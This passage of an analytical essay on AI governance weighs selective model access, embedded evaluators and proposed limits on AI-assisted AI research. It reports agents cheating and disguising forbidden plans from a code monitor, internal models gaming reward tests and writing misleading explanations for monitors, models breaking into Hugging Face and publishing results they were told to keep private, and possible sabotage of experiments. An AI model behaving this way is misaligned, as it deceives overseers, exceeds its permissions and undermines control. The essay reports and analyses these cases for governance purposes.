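For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

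The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas based on how they performed. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The scoring rule probably widened the gap, because a promising first attempt that missed one benchmark scored zero, and only the agents could correct theirs. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and scored above zero.

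A chart in Anthropic's summary of the study makes the agents' lead over the humans look especially wide. On deception, it compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85 percent of the gap, with the average of six researchers' proposals, which closed 20 percent. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

Another experiment came closer to the work of a frontier developer. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the result doesn't show that the training would work as well in real use or after further training on other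 tasks.

### Whether safety help can be kept separate

Outside researchers could do much of this without special access. Opus 4.8 was publicly available, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results, so a recipient may not need much expertise to work on failures that can be measured well. Special access would matter more for harder problems, which may need a stronger model than the public can buy.

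However, the same agents could do capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. The set-up closely resembles PostTrainBench, where agents try to raise a small model's test scores. Someone could replace the deception benchmarks with programming ones and leave the rest almost unchanged. Anthropic has published the software that runs its agents so that others can use it to align their own models, but they can also adapt it for capabilities research.

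Some safety improvements also help sell a model, because customers want one that invents fewer facts and resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A developer that can fix a new model's behaviour in days can also deploy that model sooner, which may speed up frontier AI development.

The developer could run the agents itself and publish their findings instead of giving others access to the model. In the study, each agent wrote a short paper on its method before testing it, so outsiders could use the method without having the model. But the developer would then choose which failures to study, and might avoid those that embarrass it.

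Another option is to let approved researchers run projects on the developer's servers after an AI monitor checks each project. The study used a monitor that read the code for every method and rejected any that broke the rules. Such a monitor would have more information than Fable 5's safeguard, because it could examine a project's training data and goal.

The reviewer could still make mistakes. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the eight produced a leading result. A company that wanted to use a safety programme to build a better product would probably try harder to disguise its plan, and its project might also be real safety research.

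A limit on computing power would make such misuse less valuable. It would hardly have hindered this study, where half an hour on one chip was enough. But Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those failures would take many long runs. The safety research that most needs a powerful model may therefore be the hardest to separate from frontier development.

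They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability researchers get feedback more easily. The best argument for selective access is that if everyone gets the same model, capabilities research may speed up more than safety research. Giving safety researchers a stronger model or earlier access could offset some of that difference. This would work best for researchers at universities and nonprofits that do not build frontier models. Many safety researchers work for companies that do, and a developer cannot easily help a rival's safety team without helping the rest of the company.

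### Evaluators need to see more than they need to build

An evaluator may need to examine a company's unreleased models, training records and logs of internal use to judge whether its models are dangerous. Like the auditors' access in Forethought's proposal, this access does little to spread faster AI development.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that these steps are voluntary.

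Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some of the evidence about a model's risks would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. The company instead shows that evidence to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

The same announcement, on 15 October, said that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public.

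Withholding a model's architecture is a sensible way to let evaluators study the model without showing them how to build it. A competitor could copy the design, while someone investigating whether a model deceives its users can learn a lot from its behaviour and training records alone. Other information is harder to withhold from evaluators. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the details companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. METR faced this problem when it assessed Anthropic's research pace.

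Anthropic is developing two lower levels of access. At the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is at this level. At the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms of each.

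| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
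| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalls asking colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised so much more.

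Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve a team's members and choose which staff they speak to. These critics may not be impartial, as Balesni lost his job at OpenAI and the magazine's parent organisation has sued the company. But the agreements support the main complaint. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

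Goodfire's role is different because its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but it also helps the company build them, which speeds up a frontier developer, however slightly.

Evaluators may need automated research help too. When METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site and more records than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. If companies' research speeds up and evaluators' tools do not improve, each assessment will cover a smaller share of a company's work.

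A developer could let evaluators use its best research model on its own premises. The model and code would stay there, so the main risk of speeding up AI development elsewhere would be that evaluators used what they remembered in their next jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods.

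Better access would not solve every problem with evaluations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Commercial ties are another weakness. Anthropic is paying Accenture, already its business partner, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess.

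### Governments as recipients and gatekeepers

A government agency can test a powerful model for dangers or use it to defend public networks. CAISI and the UK's AISI already run such tests, and Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. But the same government could use a model that automates AI research to start its own frontier project. If an agency wants access to judge a risk, the developer can offer it the supervised access that suits other evaluators.

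Governments can also decide who else gets a model. The US directive that suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 took Mythos 5 offline too. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers. Both restrictions were based on concerns about hacking. They are evidence that a government can control access to a hosted model at short notice, but neither was meant to limit help with AI research.

If a model that automates research were taken offline for customers but the developer's staff could still use it, the developer would have exclusive access. A list of approved customers would let some outsiders keep up with the developer, but officials would need a rule for choosing them.

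When officials decide who can use an AI system capable of hacking, they can ask whether a customer defends important systems. For a system that automates AI research, they would have to decide whose faster progress is desirable. An official who cared most about national advantage might approve every large American developer, which would speed up the companies that are racing one another. One who cared most about safety might approve a foreign university and refuse an American company with poor safeguards.

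### Who is in the circle, and who chooses

When the leader shares a model only with selected recipients, other developers still fall behind. Suppose the worked example included a third developer that, like the follower, starts four months behind the leader. If the leader gives only the follower full access, the follower stays four months behind. After a year, the third developer is about 30 months of progress behind the leader, the same as if the leader had shared nothing.

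Banks included in Glasswing could look for flaws in their own systems before other banks could. Repairs to shared software such as Linux reduced this unfairness, but a developer left out of an AI research programme would get no such repairs. Members are also not fully independent, because the developer hosting the system can withdraw access from a partner that becomes troublesome.

Access for fifty organisations is still much wider than access for one company. When many outsiders use a model, its developer will find it harder to hide what the model can do. An evaluator who can publish unwelcome findings is a check on the company even without the computing power to compete with it. Wider access addresses the worry about secrecy better than the worry about power, because knowing that a company is far ahead does not let anyone catch up.

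It also matters who chooses the recipients. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public organisations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. The case for such a body is stronger for AI research, because a developer has much more to gain by denying rivals its best research model than Anthropic had by refusing Mythos Preview to a bank or a maintainer of open-source software.

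## Rules on using AI for AI research that bind the leading developer too

A developer that carefully chooses who receives its AI systems can still use its best model for its own research as much as it likes. Some proposals would restrict this internal use. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai would stop only the leading developer from using its top model for frontier research. Jacob Brinton would stop every developer from doing AI research with models it has not released. OpenAI's chief scientist wants all developers to halt at an agreed level of capability until they can monitor their models better.

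### Howard's rule for the leader

Howard posted his proposal in June 2026, during the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else would have access to it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez.

Howard had already warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that regulating the development of models, instead of their use, could create a disastrous imbalance of power. His 2026 rule restricts one use by one company and leaves everyone else free to develop what they like.

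His claim about the frontier is right at first, because a follower that uses the top model to reach that model's level has not moved the frontier. But the leader still has its researchers, chips and older models, so it slows down but doesn't stop. And the followers have no reason to stop once they have caught up.

In the worked example with σ at 1, the leader starts four months ahead, and the AI model raises a developer's pace from 1 to 3.16 months of progress per month. Under Howard's rule the leader moves at 1 and the follower at 3.16, so the follower catches up in just under two months. It then has the top-ranked model and must stop using it for frontier research, but it can switch to the old leader's model, which is almost as good, and hardly slow down. After a year the frontier has advanced by about 34 months of progress, compared with 38 if the leader had used its own model throughout.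 The rule therefore reduces progress by only the four months that separated the two developers at the start.

A stricter version would bar the leading developer from using any AI model for frontier research. Two evenly matched developers would then keep overtaking each other, each moving at a speed of 1 when ahead and 3.16 when behind, and the frontier would advance at about 2.1. With five developers it would advance at about 2.7, because four of them would always be moving at full speed. The rule therefore slows the frontier less when more developers are close to it. It would still stop one company from getting far ahead, which was Howard's other concern.

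The rule applies to only one company at a time, so somebody has to decide which company is in the lead. Different models can come first on different benchmarks, and a developer could avoid first place by keeping its best model out of the rankings. The rule would therefore have to cover unreleased models, which outsiders cannot rank without access.

Inspectors would also need to separate frontier research from the company's other uses of the model. They could read the logs of internal use, but they would have the same difficulty as Fable 5's classifier in telling frontier research from ordinary programming. A leader that cheated without being caught would move at a speed of 3.16 and keep its four-month lead, whereas one that complied would lose that lead within two months.

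### Brinton's rule for unreleased models

Brinton's November 2026 proposal would let developers use only publicly released models for their own AI research. The leading developer could still use its best released model, but it would lose the kind of head start that the leader of OpenAI's Codex described when he called GPT-6 Astra the company's biggest competitive advantage before its release.

Brinton estimates that, averaged over time, the best internal model scores about 5 points higher than the best public model on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. METR's chart of Anthropic's released and unreleased models has the scores and dates needed to calculate this gap.

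The gap between a company's internal and public models can vary a lot around its average. Suppose each new model scores 10 points more than the last, and the company keeps it internal for half the time until the next one is ready. The gap is then 10 points half the time and zero the other half, which averages 5. Exclusive access is worth most just after the company finishes a model. Some gaps are also much smaller than the average. For example, two of Anthropic's unreleased models differed from their probable public versions by less than 2 points.

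Five points is about two months of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, and four months at its earlier rate of about 15.

The effect on research speed is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that each point on Epoch's similar index makes research staff 9 percent more productive. Five points would then make them 54 percent more productive, which would raise the pace of research by 24 percent in the worked example with σ at 1. A developer that followed Brinton's rule without changing its release dates would therefore slow its research by about a fifth. That estimate is probably too high, because the productivity figure comes from a staff survey that Cunningham and colleagues distrust, and the two indexes may not have the same scale.

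But a developer could also comply by releasing its models sooner. At present, an extra month of testing before release delays sales, but the research staff can already use the model. Under Brinton's rule, that month would delay research too, so the company would have a stronger reason to cut the tests short. If it released every model on the day it was finished, the frontier would move as fast as before and everyone else would speed up.

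The rule therefore needs a minimum testing standard set by someone other than the company. It would then slow research by roughly the time the tests take. Without that standard, I expect the rule would lead to early releases more than to slower research, at least among companies in a close race.

A company could also release a model but keep a less restricted version for its own staff. *Model access for third parties* lists several ways outsiders get worse access than a developer's staff. The developer may never release its best models, release them late, or add safeguards that do not apply to insiders. Brinton's rule deals with the first two but leaves a loophole for the third, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. If the release of Fable 5 made those weights "public", Anthropic's researchers could keep the full research help that its customers do not get. To close the loophole,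 the rule would have to require staff to use the same version as customers, with the same refusals.

Models that are too dangerous to sell are a harder case, because the rule would keep them out of all AI research, including safety research. An exemption for safety research would be reasonable, but automated safety research can closely resemble capabilities research.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes instead that a lab that uses a model internally must also serve it to researchers at other labs. This would keep dangerous models out of public hands, but it would give them to the developers best able to use them to speed up AI development further. According to the same post, companies already want each other's tools. For example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

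Brinton's rule would bind every developer that has a better model than the ones it sells. It is easier to check than Howard's, since release dates are public and a log can record which model answered each request. The main difficulty is testing, because a company has to run an unreleased model to test it, and a realistic test of research ability is a real research problem whose solution the company could keep. In the same calculation, a developer that broke the rule while the others kept it would gain a little under three months of progress in a year.

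### Whether to keep future models internal

Some people at the leading companies have been considering nearly the opposite of Brinton's rule. Axios reported on 24 November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether future frontier models should be kept for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some of them thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

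They worried mainly that more capable models get better at cheating on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some of the most advanced internal models reportedly wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

If AI companies kept models that automate AI research for internal use and did nothing else, exclusive access would become normal, and frontier AI development would continue at full speed.

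IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Anthropic telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company added that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, a narrower statement that does not cover internal use.

Anthropic is right about internal models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already criticised safety policies that concentrate on testing before release. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 support this. Both involved models that the public could not use, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging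 Face. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub.

A model that helps with AI research could do damage without leaving the company's computers. It could alter a few numbers in an experiment or steer researchers away from a useful result. The researchers would struggle to notice, because nobody knows in advance what a new experiment should show.

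After the GitHub incident, OpenAI stopped using the model internally until it had improved the safeguards. One employee, who posts as Roon, approved of this even though it came "at expense to internal acceleration". So a developer can restrict its own use of a model when it wants to. OpenAI alone also decided when the restriction would end.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends that companies not delay a release unless they also slow development and internal use. Otherwise, a company can use one model to build a more capable one before outsiders can examine the first. This danger in the gap between internal use and public release is a good argument for Brinton's rule if the tests are adequate.

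Business Today mentions that one compromise under consideration is for companies to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Outsiders would get some of the benefits and see more of what the model can do, but the compromise would not limit the developer's own research. Business Today also reports that Anthropic decided to delay pretraining a recent model while it strengthened security, which did hold back the developer.

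### Common limits on development

Other proposals would limit progress itself, whichever AI tools a developer uses. They include the letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control*, 2026).

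In September, the news agency ANI listed the essay's three steps as embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, which is consistent with its policy of pausing only if it has a clear lead.

Amodei wanted to limit the rate of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, instead proposes a level that developers would agree not to pass until they reach a safety milestone. He would base this level partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

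Language models learn to predict the next token. Before each token of a test text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln(pᵢ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token number *i*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. For example, if the model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, their average is 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

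OpenAI measures this on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of the training data. The levels and abilities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. The third column is a conversion, assuming natural logarithms, to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What appeared |
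|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that later training mainly draws it out. New abilities have appeared at particular levels of perplexity, and no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and OpenAI may not be testing for the right ones.

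He also thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027". His example is mathematics, where an upgrade to the model at 0.76 led to answers to a series of long-standing questions. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but doubts it will speed up that work as much. Developers would therefore agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before going past it. One possible requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

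There is still little evidence of an avalanche. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

### How well perplexity would work as a limit

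Perplexity does not depend on who or what did the research, so an inspector would not have to decide whether a request to an internal model counted as AI research. That decision is the hardest part of enforcing Howard's or Brinton's rule. A developer can also measure perplexity while training a model and stop before the model passes the limit, whereas many other tests are informative only once the model exists.

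A limit on perplexity also accounts for better algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not. Better algorithms let a company train a stronger model with the same chips, so a limit on chips alone would become looser every year.

But perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's level would have allowed almost all of that progress. This seems to me the most serious flaw, and the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to make up for it.

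Scores from different labs are also not directly comparable, an objection Microsoft's AI chief raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a whole file, but one company's system splits it into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.8, the second's is 1.0, although they predicted the file equally well.

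Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but not the differences in training data, which may give OpenAI's models an advantage on OpenAI's code. A fair comparison needs a neutral test text that no developer has trained on and that someone trustworthy keeps secret.

The lowest possible score is also unknown, because part of any text is unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* includes Pachocki's warning that, near that minimum, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Equal steps between successive limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test data are limited.

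For now, Mowshowitz would have each company publish its own series, so that outsiders can at least see whether its progress is speeding up. This would be useful even if nobody agreed to a limit. Publication also helps competitors see where a company stands, a drawback Pachocki accepts.

### Sharing models under a common limit

A common limit would remove one of the main arguments against sharing. Suppose developers agree to stop at a limit 6 months of progress beyond the leader's current level. In the worked example, the leader reaches the limit in about two months. The follower has 10 months of progress to cover, which takes 10 months without the AI model and a little over three with it. Sharing gets the follower to the limit sooner, but the frontier still stops there, even if the follower has more chips.

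The leading developer also has less to lose by sharing, because it must wait at the limit anyway. Bostrom's cautious developer, which needs six months to make its system safe, could take those months without losing first place.

If a rule instead limits everyone's pace to 1.5, a follower without the AI model still moves at 1 and falls another half a month behind every month. With the model, the follower can also reach 1.5, and the lead stays at four months. Sharing the model then keeps power from becoming more concentrated without making the frontier faster.

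Both results depend on the limit binding every recipient. A developer can make compliance a condition of hosted access and close the account of anyone who breaks it. It can't do this with an open-weight model. Most people who download one could not afford a frontier training run, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot might come close to the limit by using one. Recipients could also use a shared model to improve the later stages of training, which a perplexity limit barely covers.

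Developers who reach the limit and wait there also create a problem, because many of them would start the next stage level with one another. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the most risk in that situation. The milestone for lifting the limit would have to require much better safety methods than developers had when they stopped, or the agreement would only have postponed a closer race.

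### What inspectors could check

A common limit would bind every developer able to train a model at that level. These companies are few, but they are in more than one country. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's proposal. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers capability tests, but he complains that the company has not named a specific alternative measure.

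A developer that cheated by secretly continuing at 3.16 while everyone else waited at the limit would be more than nine months of progress ahead after three months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with exclusive access to an AI system that speeds up research has every reason to guard it, and a cheating company would have even more reason to hide it. A developer would gain less by breaking Howard's or Brinton's rules, because its competitors would still be making progress.

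Inspectors would need a complete list of large training runs, and they would have to test the finished models on the secret text themselves. They could run these tests without learning a model's architecture, so embedded evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic might be able to run them without seeing the company's most valuable secrets. Checking a known run seems feasible, but making sure there are no others is much harder, especially in a country that does not admit inspectors. Records of how the company uses its chips and protection for employees who report hidden runs would help.

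Existing American law does not limit how much AI a developer may use in its research. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to report to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports are private, and according to Transformer, the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. "There's no way to know from the outside," says Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that works on AI legislation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical language on internal use. From January 2028, Illinois will require auditors to check whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are adequate.

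OpenAI's Sam Altman has linked common limits to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six technology companies promised to develop safety standards. As Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes, President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Such a promise might be enough for companies to start publishing their scores, but I doubt it would keep a company within a limit if its managers suspected a competitor of cheating.

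### Opposition to a slowdown

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, considers fears about unreleased models a distraction and does not think they justify regulation. If the models prove unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He also said that developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability for any damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. He implies that companies already have good reason to be careful.

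Liability gives companies an incentive, but it works badly for this problem. A company that is hacked can win damages in court, but nobody can sue over AI developing too quickly for governments to adapt. A company also cannot pay the full cost of a catastrophe if that cost exceeds the company's assets. Huang also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips to the developers that a slowdown would restrict.

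Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. In September, Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". That guardrail depends entirely on who is president, and it offers no protection against the danger Forethought describes, in which a head of state uses AI to take control.

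A better argument for their side is that a limit may not bind everyone. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers a few months behind them would soon catch up and could keep going. The American companies would then have to resume or give up the lead, and the pause would have given them a few months for safety work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit.

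Other critics doubt the motives of the companies calling for rules. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that they are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that mandatory audits and embedded evaluators need legal and compliance staff whom large labs can afford more easily than small ones. This is a fair objection to audits that apply to everyone, but a weaker one to a limit on capability, because the limit would stop the most advanced companies first and leave smaller developers free to catch up.
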